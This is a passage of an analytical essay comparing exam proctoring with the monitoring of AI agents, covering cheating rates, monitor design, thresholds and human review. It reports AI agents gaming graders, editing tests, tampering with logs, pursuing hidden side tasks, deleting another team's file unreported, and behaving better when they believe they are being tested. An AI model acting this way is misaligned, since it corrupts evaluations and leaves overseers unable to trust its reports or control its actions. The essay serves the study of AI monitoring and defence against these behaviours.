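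England's university regulator, the Office for Students, took a similar position in November. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) quotes The Guardian's summary of that position, that universities should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations, and argues that protecting the integrity of assessment doesn't require scrapping coursework. In *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, the e-Assessment Association accepts that remote exams without effective safeguards are vulnerable and that telling students not to use AI is pointless if nobody can enforce it, but it also opposes a return to older forms of assessment.

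The critics have a reasonable objection to blocking. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) thinks analogue exams test students' skills poorly. If graduates will use computers and AI at work, an exam that removes both may be secure but measure the wrong thing. This matters more for an exam on data analysis, for example, than for one on basic anatomy.

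#### Returns to test centers

Two large professional exams were supervised remotely, by people or software, but most of that remote testing has ended. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students according to The Accountant, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. A later review concluded that the remote exams had become harder to supervise effectively. Since March 2026, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, students have had to take its scheduled exams in a center unless their country has none. One sustainability diploma remains available remotely everywhere.

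The LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, followed with a move to in-person testing in August 2026. The ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to cheating services that had targeted the remote test in mainland China. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, still lets some people test at home, mainly those who live far from a center or need certain accommodations, such as a human reader who would disturb others.

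In *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), LSAC's head of LSAT operations reports that remote test takers were 40% of the total but accounted for most score holds, in which LSAC delays a result. Even if "most" means just over half, a remote test taker was at least 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as someone in a test center. This may point to weaker security in remote testing, but a held score isn't a proven violation, and LSAC doesn't say how many holds ended in one. Remote sessions may simply produce more odd-looking data.

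Neither organization has given a detection rate for its remote exams, so their decisions are weak evidence about how much cheating the proctors missed. They are better evidence about the burden of blocking remote exams, which was low for most test takers. Most ACCA students already chose test centers. Of the people who took the LSAT within the US in November 2025, 93% lived within an hour of a center and 99.7% within three hours. Both organizations kept remote exams as an exception where the burden was high.

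Exceptions that let students take exams at home also need protection against abuse, since anyone who wants to cheat at home now has a reason to seek one. ACCA voids a student's result if they take a remote exam in a different country from the one they gave when booking.

### Cheating on CAISI's own tests

A company that runs an AI agent has an advantage over an exam provider because it often controls the computer the agent works on. It can decide which files exist there, which websites the agent can reach and what goes into the log. But agents still find gaps that the people who set up the computer overlooked.

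The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, went back through its old logs to see how often this had happened. The logs came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, described the results. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, so that the result no longer measures the intended skill. There are two types:

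- **Solution contamination** means that the agent gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by finding a published solution online. A student with smuggled notes does much the same.
- **Grader gaming** means that the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the task was for. A coding agent might make the tests pass while leaving the fault in place.

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Type of cheating | Share of logs with successful cheating |
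|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybench** | Solve security puzzles by finding a hidden string | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Fix real past faults in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Same | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| **CVE-Bench (internal version)** | Exploit a known software flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The smaller percentages come from very few cases. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once. CAISI found two successful cases of solution contamination, both by OpenAI's o3, and five of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. The grader-gaming rate for o4-mini alone was 1%, five times the figure in the table. On Cybench, CAISI found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

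The 4.8% on CVE-Bench, by contrast, probably reflects faults in a few of the 15 tasks at least as much as any difference between models. Several models cheated successfully, mostly on those tasks, where they could produce the required effect without using the intended flaw. The table is a poor guide to how often current agents cheat, because all these models are more than a year old and the logs came from tests that CAISI had run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts.

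#### Why the rates are lower bounds

People at CAISI checked every successful case the software found, which should have removed most false alarms. Nobody could check the cheating the software missed. The true rates may therefore be higher than those in the table but are unlikely to be much lower.

The table also leaves out failed attempts, which were far more common. In one analysis, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of these guesses succeeded. Guessing isn't usually cheating when a human student does it, but models also tried to change the tests that would judge their work. Failed cheating doesn't distort a benchmark score, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can be trusted should count it too, since the agent tried to do the same thing either way.

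Spot checks can also easily miss cheating this rare. At a rate of 0.3%, a person who reads 100 random Cybench logs and recognizes every successful cheat has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of seeing even one. They would need to read about 1,000 logs for a 95% chance. This is why CAISI had AI models read every log.

### How CAISI's review tool scores a log

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure. Each reviewer model receives:

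1. a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, plus a category for anything else;
2. the full transcript, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results;
3. background on the task, including the agent's score and the intended solution.

The reviewer then names any kinds of cheating it finds. For each one, it gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to a successful result. Three models review each transcript separately, and the tool combines their scores. CAISI reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. A case scored 8, 4 and 2, for example, would average 4.7 and be left out, even though one reviewer was fairly sure.

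Using several reviewers reduces the effect of an occasional mistake by one of them. Their disagreements also helped CAISI's staff find unclear rules. The staff deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, read what these had flagged, and then tightened the rules. If a reviewer's rules are too narrow at the start, its designers never see the cases they forgot to describe. CAISI has since contributed its methods to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the joint paper covers each step from preparing the logs to validating the reviewer.

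#### Why the intended solution helps

At first, the reviewers often couldn't tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the staff added the score to the background information.

Reviewers also raised false alarms over honest solutions, particularly on security puzzles. Puzzle designers hide answers in many places, so an agent that finds one in an odd file may have solved the puzzle or stumbled on a leak. A reviewer with the official solution can check whether the agent was supposed to look there. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, having the solution made reviewers significantly more reliable. It also allows a much simpler rule, which is to flag every successful solution that differs from the official one and let people sort out the harmless ones.

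Outside a test, there is usually no intended solution to give the monitor. A company asks an agent to fix a fault because nobody has fixed it yet, and the company may welcome an unexpected approach. The closest substitute is probably a description of what the task should involve, such as the systems the agent needs to use and the data it needs to read. A monitor could then flag an agent that opened the payroll records during a formatting task. This would catch less than a full solution does, because an agent could do something harmful using only the expected files.

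The official solutions used to detect solution contamination also need protection, because they cause contamination if the agent can read them. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request or make them hard for automated programs to collect.

### What to close off for an agent

CAISI changed its own tests after the review, and recommends that other testers consider several measures:

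- **Limit internet access.** CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In security tests, agents may install software packages and visit approved sites.
- **Protect whatever decides the score.** The agent shouldn't be able to change the tests that judge its work.
- **Remove leaked answers.** They can survive in configuration files, leftover documents or the history of a code project.
- **Repair faulty tasks.** Where a task has an unintended way through, its designers can close it.
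- **Add checks the agent doesn't know about.** A solution that satisfies only the visible tests will then fail.

Five models edited test code on SWE-bench Verified, but none gained anything because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. The attempts still appeared in the logs. Blocks that also leave a record are the most useful to a company, because they prevent the harm and show that the agent tried. Removing the opportunity entirely can be safer, but the company learns less, because good behavior on a computer with no secrets or internet access doesn't show what the agent would do if it had them.

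Blocking can prevent legitimate uses by agents, as it can by students. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation, as a human programmer would. A test that blocks this access may understate what the agent can do in real use. In ordinary work, an agent without access may be unable to finish the job. CAISI's compromise of allowing approved sites resembles LSAC's exceptions, because both permit a few things that people or agents have good reason to use.

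A monitor can hardly recognize off-task behavior if the task's rules are unclear, and unclear rules caused some of the apparent cheating. CAISI hadn't told agents that they couldn't look up answers to Cybench puzzles online. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict. They forbade any additional information about the flaw, although CAISI staff thought it reasonable to download and inspect the program's source code. The new instructions allow this and state separately what remains forbidden. After the change, the reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

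An agent can still break rules stated in its prompt. CAISI recommends enforcing them by discarding results that involved cheating or, if violations are common, having a model check each result and mark violations as failures. This works for tests because scoring can wait until someone has checked the log, but it helps much less when an agent has already deleted something.

### Should a monitor read the agent's reasoning?

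After setting up the computer, the company has to decide how much of the log to show its monitor. Showing more gives the monitor more information, but some of it comes from the agent under suspicion, and some may come from an attacker.

| Part of the log | What it can tell the monitor | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's messages** | What the user asked for and allowed | The monitor may read too much into a vague approval |
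| **The agent's commands** | What the agent did or tried to do | The monitor may not know why, or where a detail came from |
| **Tool results** | What the agent learned before it acted | A web page or file may contain planted instructions |
| **The agent's reasoning and explanations** | What the agent was planning | The agent may talk the monitor into approval |

Anthropic's auto mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. Anthropic also excluded tool results because they could contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they seem to contain such instructions.

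As a result, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, but it then performed worse on actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic suspects that the shorter log is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favorably. When given only commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested. A monitor needs some evidence of what the user wanted, or it can't tell a deletion the user asked for from an unauthorized one.

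Leaving out the context can cause problems when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as a user message, so everything in it appears authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the human's request. It also checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case planted instructions redirected that agent while it worked.

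The best argument for reading the reasoning is that it can reveal a plan when the actions look innocent. In tests from January 2026, METR found that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's completed side tasks when they could not see its reasoning and 80% when they could. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience because the monitors had different tasks. METR's monitors were looking for a hidden second task, which an agent may well mention while it plans. Anthropic's classifier was mostly judging whether the user had permitted a visible action, and the agent's opinion adds little to that judgment and may mislead.

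An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that looks for serious misconduct, as it did when Anthropic replayed the worst of its break-ins. The model apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and one that was could presumably do more damage. An agent that knew its reasoning was under review might leave its plan out of that reasoning.

A sensible arrangement is to use two monitors. One sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and can block or flag based on those. The other also reads the agent's reasoning and can add a flag but can't remove one, so the reasoning can count against the agent but never in its favor. Anthropic similarly describes its classifier and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary. A rule about actions can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning, and reasoning may reveal the intent behind actions that look harmless.

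Using two monitors produces more false alarms. If each flags 5% of innocent sessions, together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. With METR's average detection rates, the pair would catch at least 80% of side tasks, and more if the monitor without the reasoning caught some that the other missed. If it caught none of those, the company would get more false alarms without catching any more side tasks, so the company should test the pair on planted transcripts before relying on it.

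### What agent logs offer that a webcam doesn't

An agent's log can contain the exact text of each command and its output, so a reviewer doesn't need to guess whether the agent opened a file. The system may fail to log some actions, just as a camera may miss material elsewhere in a student's bedroom, but a company can do much more to fix gaps in its logs than a proctor can do to see the rest of the room.

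Logs are also easy to search again when someone learns what to look for. CAISI found its cases in logs it had collected earlier for other reasons. The SWE-bench project publishes the logs behind its rankings, so when people discovered that agents could find answers in a code project's history, they could check which earlier results this had affected. Universities can keep exam videos too, but a better detector can't recover what the camera didn't capture, and keeping hours of footage from inside students' homes is harder to justify than keeping logs.

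A company can also replay an agent's session by restoring the computer to its earlier state and giving the agent the same instructions, perhaps 100 times. It can change one detail, such as a rule in the prompt, and see whether the behavior changes. A university can't rerun an exam this way because the student would remember the first attempt. Replays are imperfect, since an agent may act differently each time and outside websites may have changed, but they can show whether a suspicious action was a fluke.

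Even a complete log leaves some things out:

- **Effects elsewhere.** The log may show that the agent sent a command to another computer without showing everything that happened there.
- **Permission.** A user may have approved something in a meeting or another chat, and the monitor won't know.
- **Success.** CAISI's reviewers needed the score because the transcript alone often didn't tell them whether the agent had completed the task.
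- **Unwritten intentions.** The log contains the reasoning that the agent wrote down, sometimes only in summary, and this may not be the real cause of what it did.

A company can fix some of these gaps by collecting logs from the other computers, attaching the user's approvals to the task, and storing the result next to the transcript. More logs wouldn't fix the last gap, because no log can show for certain what the agent was trying to do. The company has to judge that from the agent's actions, preferably over many sessions.

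The log must also be somewhere the agent can't change it. Some agents have tampered with records during tests, and an altered log is worse than one with gaps, because the reviewer may take it for a complete account. The exam equivalent would be a student who could edit the webcam footage before handing it in. Keeping the log on a separate computer that the agent can't access blocks this tampering and barely interferes with the agent's legitimate work.

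## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Someone has to decide how high a suspicion score must be to raise an alarm. A low threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent sessions. Testers can measure both effects by running the monitor on planted violations and honest sessions. To predict how many alarms will be correct, they also need the base rate, meaning how often violations occur, which nobody knows exactly for exams or agents.

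### How to calculate precision

Suppose that a monitor has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, and that the base rate is *b*. Among *N* sessions, *Nb* contain a violation, and the monitor flags *Ndb* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are innocent, and it flags *Nf*(1 − *b*) of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

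With the rates from the earlier example (*d* = 80%, *f* = 5%, *b* = 2%), this again gives about 25%.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by *d*/*f*, which is 16 here. The odds were 1 to 49 before the flag, so they are 16 to 49 after it.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the other two rates.

| Base rate | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 0.5% false alarms |
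|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 95% |
| **2%** | 25% | 77% |
| **0.1%** | 1.6% | 14% |
| **0.01%** | 0.2% | 1.6% |

When violations are rare, a tenfold drop in their rate lowers precision about as much as a tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate. Catching more violations does little to raise precision. At a base rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a monitor that caught every violation would have a precision of only 29%. Halving the false-alarm rate without catching more violations would bring precision to about 40%.

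### A fixed threshold or a fixed share of sessions

A university can flag every session above a set score, or rank the sessions and review a fixed share, as Eindhoven does with its top 20%. The two rules give very different results when the amount of cheating changes. In this example with 1,000 sessions, the fixed threshold has the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before.

| Cheats among 1,000 students | Flags with a fixed threshold | Flags with the top 20% rule |
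|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50, none correct | 200, none correct |
| **20** | 65, of which 16 correct | 200, of which at most 20 correct |
| **400** | 350, of which 320 correct | 200, all correct at best |

The top 20% rule flags a fifth of the students even if nobody cheats. If 2% cheat, its precision can't exceed 10%, even if every cheater scores above every honest student. If 40% cheat, it misses at least half of the cheaters. A student's chance of a review also depends on how everyone else behaved, which is hard to justify to the student.

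One advantage of the top 20% rule is that the university knows in advance how many recordings its staff will have to watch. The rule also works when nobody knows what a particular score means, because it only requires cheats to rank above honest students. Interpreting scores was a problem at Twente, where every cheat scored below Proctorio's default threshold for high suspicion.

A company that reviews agent transcripts offline could flag a fixed share of them, because it has all the transcripts before it ranks them. A monitor that blocks actions live needs a fixed threshold, because it has to allow or block each action before the later ones exist.

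### An exam app that flagged everyone

A fixed threshold can be badly wrong if its designers guess how much suspicious behavior is normal. *Efficiency, Usability, and Outcomes of Proctored Next-Level Exams for Proficiency Testing* (Schoenmakers and Wens, 2021) describes a supervisor app that four Flemish universities used for an admission exam in family medicine. Of the 593 candidates, 472 took the exam remotely with the app and 121 took it on campus.

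The app added 0.1 to a candidate's suspicion rating for each suspicious event, such as leaving the exam page, returning to it, disconnecting from the internet or making a noise. A group of experts agreed that a rating of 0.5 was suspicious. Since leaving and returning counted separately, a candidate who looked at another window three times would have reached that rating.

Teachers and exam supervisors tried the app first, deliberately behaving suspiciously. After the first session, the team raised the threshold to 1 and separated noises from the other events. Even so, the app flagged every candidate within minutes of the start of the real exam, because the microphones were picking up crying children, birdsong, slamming doors and street work. The team had to raise the volume at which the app counted a sound.

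Twenty-two of the 472 remote candidates had a rating above 1, all because of noise. The staff watched live and reviewed recordings afterwards, and judged none of the 22 fraudulent. The supervisors themselves noticed two other candidates typing more than a multiple-choice exam required. Both were searching for words in the reading text.

If nobody cheated, the false-alarm rate was 22 of 472, or 4.7%, with an interval of about 3% to 7%. A few undetected cheats would barely change this figure. But it depends on the adjusted sound level, since the false-alarm rate was near 100% at the original setting.

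The pilot did not measure how many cheats the app missed. Schoenmakers and Wens call the app accurate because it detected all suspicious events, but those events were just the ones the app counted. Nobody planted cheats in the real exam, so there may have been none to catch, or several that neither the app nor the staff noticed. Precision would be zero in both cases, because *db* in the formula is zero if nobody cheats and also if the app catches none of those who do.

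The remote candidates averaged 72 out of 100 and the campus candidates 72.8, so the exam results showed no sign of widespread, effective cheating. But they don't rule out cheating on a smaller scale. If 24 remote candidates had each gained ten points by cheating, the remote average would have risen by only half a point. The candidates also chose where to take the exam, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

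The team's adjustments were sensible, but they show how easily a threshold can drift upward, because people complain about false alarms immediately and don't see missed violations. A company that keeps adjusting its agent monitor until the complaints stop should rerun its planted transcripts after every change, or it won't know which violations the monitor no longer catches.

### How common cheating is in exams

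Most estimates of the base rate of cheating in exams come from asking students. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) combined 19 studies with 4,672 participants. Overall, 44.7% admitted cheating in an online exam. The share was 29.9% in samples taken before the pandemic and 54.7% in those taken during it.

These figures probably understate how many students have ever cheated. Students have a reason not to admit it, and Newton told Times Higher Education that the surveys most likely under-report it. The samples are also weak, since at least 23 of the 25 consisted of whoever chose to answer, and only ten came with enough information to calculate a response rate.

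But the same figures are probably too high to use as *b*, because they count students who had *ever* cheated in an online exam. Suppose each student had taken ten exams. If the 44.7% who cheated had each done so once, the base rate per exam would be 4.5%. If they had cheated every time, it would be 44.7%. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision would be 43% in the first case and 93% in the second. So we can't tell from the surveys whether most flags would be wrong or nearly all would be right.

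Asking about a shorter period narrows the range somewhat. Wonkhe's *1 in 6 university students has admitted to cheating in online exams* reports a survey that asked about a single year. If those students took four online exams that year, the base rate would be between 4% and 17% per exam.

The answers also depend heavily on what counts as cheating. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* cites surveys of American medical students in which the share who admitted cheating ranged from 58% in 1980 to 4.7% in 1996. The 1980 survey counted getting answers from classmates who had already taken the exam as cheating. In the 1996 survey, 39% said they had seen others cheat, so either a few students cheated where many could see them or many who cheated didn't admit it. Neither survey covered online exams.

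Exam scores offer some evidence for a lower base rate. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* compared students' scores in unproctored online exams with their scores in person and found a correlation of 0.59. In a semester with only in-person exams, scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.74, about the most one could expect. Cheating may therefore have been uncommon, or it may have been common but useless. Useless cheating would matter less for the grades but just as much for a proctor, since a student who gains nothing from hidden notes has still broken the rules.

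### How often AI agents cheat

Asking works even less well with agents. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. But testers have the logs, so they can count violations instead of relying on confessions.

AISI used an AI monitor to read the logs of its security tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string without leaving the permitted systems. It counted a run as cheating if the model attempted something out of scope or forbidden, whether or not it succeeded. All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't reliably cheat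 more or less than others.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. This is only true if it raised few false alarms. The share of runs that a monitor flags, *a*, includes both kinds of flag, so *a* = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for the base rate gives:

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If AISI's monitor had an 80% detection rate and no false alarms, the true rate for GPT-5.4 would be 17.6%. With the same detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be 12.1%, which is below the reported figure. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

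Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

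A difference that large between models affects where to set the threshold. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a flag would be correct 11% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 96% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that switches to a model that covertly goes off task less often should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong, even if the monitor works as before.

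#### Why test rates may not match real use

The cheating rate for a single benchmark can vary widely between studies. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and Dheekonda, 2026) tested 22 newer models on 23 of the same puzzles and found that 37.1% of successful solutions involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it. Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all logs, not just the successful ones. A shorter version of the paper (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. So models passed by cheating in about 15% of all attempts, which is still around 50 times CAISI's rate.

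Instructions also affect the cheating rate. It fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt in that study, which listed the forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly changed. If newer models behave better when they think someone is testing them, test results will understate the base rate in real use. Tests could also overstate it, because testers often choose tasks that tempt agents to cheat, and ordinary work may do so less often.

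Reports from users can't replace these tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 incidents from public posts, but nobody knows how many sessions those users ran, so we can't calculate the rate of incidents per session.

A single base rate can also be misleading if violations cluster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A flag with the usual example rates would be right 93% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second. It therefore makes sense to lower the threshold for agents that have seen a confirmed violation. This applies even if a reviewer rejected the cheat, since in another of Vaid's experiments 34% of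 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

With one threshold, a company has to accept either many false alarms or many misses. A second, more careful check can ease this tradeoff, as the two-stage classifier in Anthropic's auto mode shows.

Neither stage has a numerical threshold that someone can turn up or down. Both read the same input, and only the final instruction makes the first stage quicker to block. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

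| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also discards about 11% of the correct flags on the real overeager actions and 4% of those on the synthetic thefts. It only reviews actions the first stage flagged, so it can't recover any that the first stage missed, and the first stage therefore has to flag actions more readily than the second.

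The 52 real overeager actions are the most relevant test but also the smallest. The 17% miss rate has a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's miss rate was 6.6%, but 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The second stage must have added misses, since it can only remove flags, but the sample is too small to estimate the increase precisely. The 1,000 synthetic thefts give a much narrower interval for the 5.7% miss rate, about 4% to 7%, but they may not resemble what a real agent would do.

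#### One million actions

The value of the second stage is clearer in absolute numbers. Suppose agents take one million actions and 100 of them are violations, a base rate of 0.01%. The miss rates used here are those for the real overeager actions.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| **Both stages** | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

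The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about 10 more violations, or roughly 7,800 fewer false alarms per extra miss. This seems clearly worthwhile if the typical missed violation is an unwanted change that someone can undo, but less so if it is the deletion of a company's only backup. A company could require a person's approval for the few actions that can't be undone, regardless of the classifier's output.

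Even with both stages, about 98% of the final flags are wrong. Detecting more violations would hardly help. If the classifier missed 30% of violations, 1.7% of the flags would be correct, and if it missed only 9%, 2.2% would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, Anthropic would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 innocent actions.

The result depends much more on the number of violations, and the 100 assumed here is invented. With 1,000 violations, 17% of the flags would be right, and with 10, only 0.2% would be. The test rates above don't directly give the rate of violations per action because they count runs. If 14.1% of runs contained one violation each and a run had 200 actions, the base rate would be 0.07% per action, and precision would be about 13%.

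A precision of 2% would be worrying if every flag led to an accusation, but less so if a false alarm led only to a retry. A threshold that is reasonable for an automatic block can therefore be far too low for a report to the police or a failed exam.

### From single actions to whole sessions

Even at 0.4% per action, false alarms add up over a long session. If errors are independent, an innocent session of *n* actions has a 0.996ⁿ chance of finishing without a block. For the 200 actions in the earlier example, that chance is about 45%, so the classifier would block at least one action in about 55% of innocent sessions. With the first stage alone, nearly every such session would have a block.

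A session of 200 actions isn't unusual. Most of the 6,390 transcripts AISI analyzed from older security tests were between 100 and 800 messages long. An action and its result are two messages, so this is very roughly 50 to 400 actions. The formula gives an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block in 50 actions and an 80% chance in 400.

Real sessions may differ from this calculation for several reasons:

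- **Many actions never reach the classifier.** A session with 200 actions may consist largely of file reads and project edits, which auto mode doesn't check.
- **False alarms probably cluster.** An agent that often uses an unfamiliar server may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, while one that only runs routine tests may never trigger any.
- **The agent reacts to a block.** It may choose a safer method for the rest of the session, or keep trying similar commands and collect more blocks.
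- **Other users' work may look different.** Anthropic measured the 0.4% on its own employees' sessions. By default, the classifier trusts only the code project the agent is working on, so a company that relies on many other services could see more false alarms until it adds them to the trusted list.

Clustering can greatly reduce the share of innocent sessions in which the classifier blocks something. Suppose that a tenth of the sessions produce all the false alarms, at 4% per action. The average is still 0.4%, but the share of innocent sessions with a block falls from 55% to 10%, and each of those sessions gets about eight blocks.

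Those sessions are also much more likely to reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, only about 1 in 80,000 innocent sessions of 200 actions would reach it. At 4%, about 1 in 80 of the unlucky sessions would, and more if the agent responded to each block by trying something similar. A company can't tell which of these situations it is in from the error rate per action, so it should also count how many innocent sessions had at least one block and how many it stopped entirely.

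## Having people review the flags

Even a well-chosen threshold achieves little if nobody checks the flags. ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring in May 2021 largely for this reason. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021) explains that the software was supposed to save instructors time, but ProctorU (2021) found that schools and testing organizations had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions.

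The company gave two other reasons. Its software flagged things a trained person would dismiss, such as a student rubbing their eyes or a barking dog, which could lead to unfair accusations. It also created too much work for instructors, who would need nine hours to review a one-hour exam taken by 150 students. That is under four minutes per student, so the estimate presumably covers only the flagged moments. Meazure Learning, ProctorU's parent company, reports in *What Is the Total Cost of Low-Cost Remote Exam Proctoring?* that its trained proctors take an average of 47 minutes per session. At that pace, reviewing the same class would take almost 118 hours.

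ProctorU had a commercial interest in this decision. It sells human proctoring, and according to Inside Higher Ed, a significant number of colleges had chosen its lower-cost, software-only service instead. The digital rights group EFF also noted that ProctorU had told a US Senate inquiry it primarily used human proctors, although it had sold an entry-level product without them for years.

To support its case, ProctorU cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where instructors had reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions. It left out the more useful result, which came from courses where the university's online education department did the reviewing. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) reports that the department had offered to review Proctorio's alerts for instructors. Instructors declined in 73% of courses, and the 14% applies only to those courses.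 In the other 27%, the department reviewed more than 90% of alerts. The instructors who declined may have cared less about alerts to begin with, but the gap is so large that who was responsible for reviewing probably mattered too. The university then made department review the default. The audit therefore supports having dedicated reviewers, but they don't need to work for the proctoring company.

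Dedicated reviewers also have to make good decisions. ProctorU's chief executive wrote in Times Higher Education that instructors receive 85% fewer flags when a proctor checks them first. We can't tell from this figure whether the proctors discard the right flags.

### Fake alerts at Duolingo

The best evidence on whether exam reviewers discard the right flags comes from the Duolingo English Test, a high-stakes remote language exam. Proctors watch recordings of the test afterwards and decide whether anyone broke the rules. Some recordings come with an alert for copy-typing, or typing out text from another source instead of composing it. The software detects copy-typing from the rhythm of the typing, such as how long each key stays down. It flags about 1% of people who aren't copy-typing.

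Duolingo tells its proctors to treat an alert as a reason to look for evidence, not as proof. In *When Machines Mislead*, three Duolingo researchers (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) tested whether proctors do this. The researchers attached fake copy-typing alerts to real recordings and mixed these into the proctors' normal work. In each of two experiments, they randomly chose 170 sessions where the software had raised no copy-typing alert and proctors had found no misconduct. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't hurt them. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were fake.

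In the first experiment, in early 2025, the proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then removed "irregular typing patterns" from its guidelines' list of suspicious behaviors, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behavior in the video. In the second experiment, in July 2025, the proctors rejected 71%.

The first result is worrying because proctors had already cleared all these sessions when there was no alert. Some might have failed a second review anyway, since the researchers picked only sessions that had passed the first, but it is hard to believe that half would have. The alert probably made ordinary behavior look suspicious.

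The old guidelines may have contributed by letting proctors count the same evidence twice. If the software raises an alert because the typing looks irregular, a proctor who then notices the irregular typing hasn't learned anything new. New evidence would be something like seeing the test taker read from a sheet of paper.

#### What this means for 100,000 honest test takers

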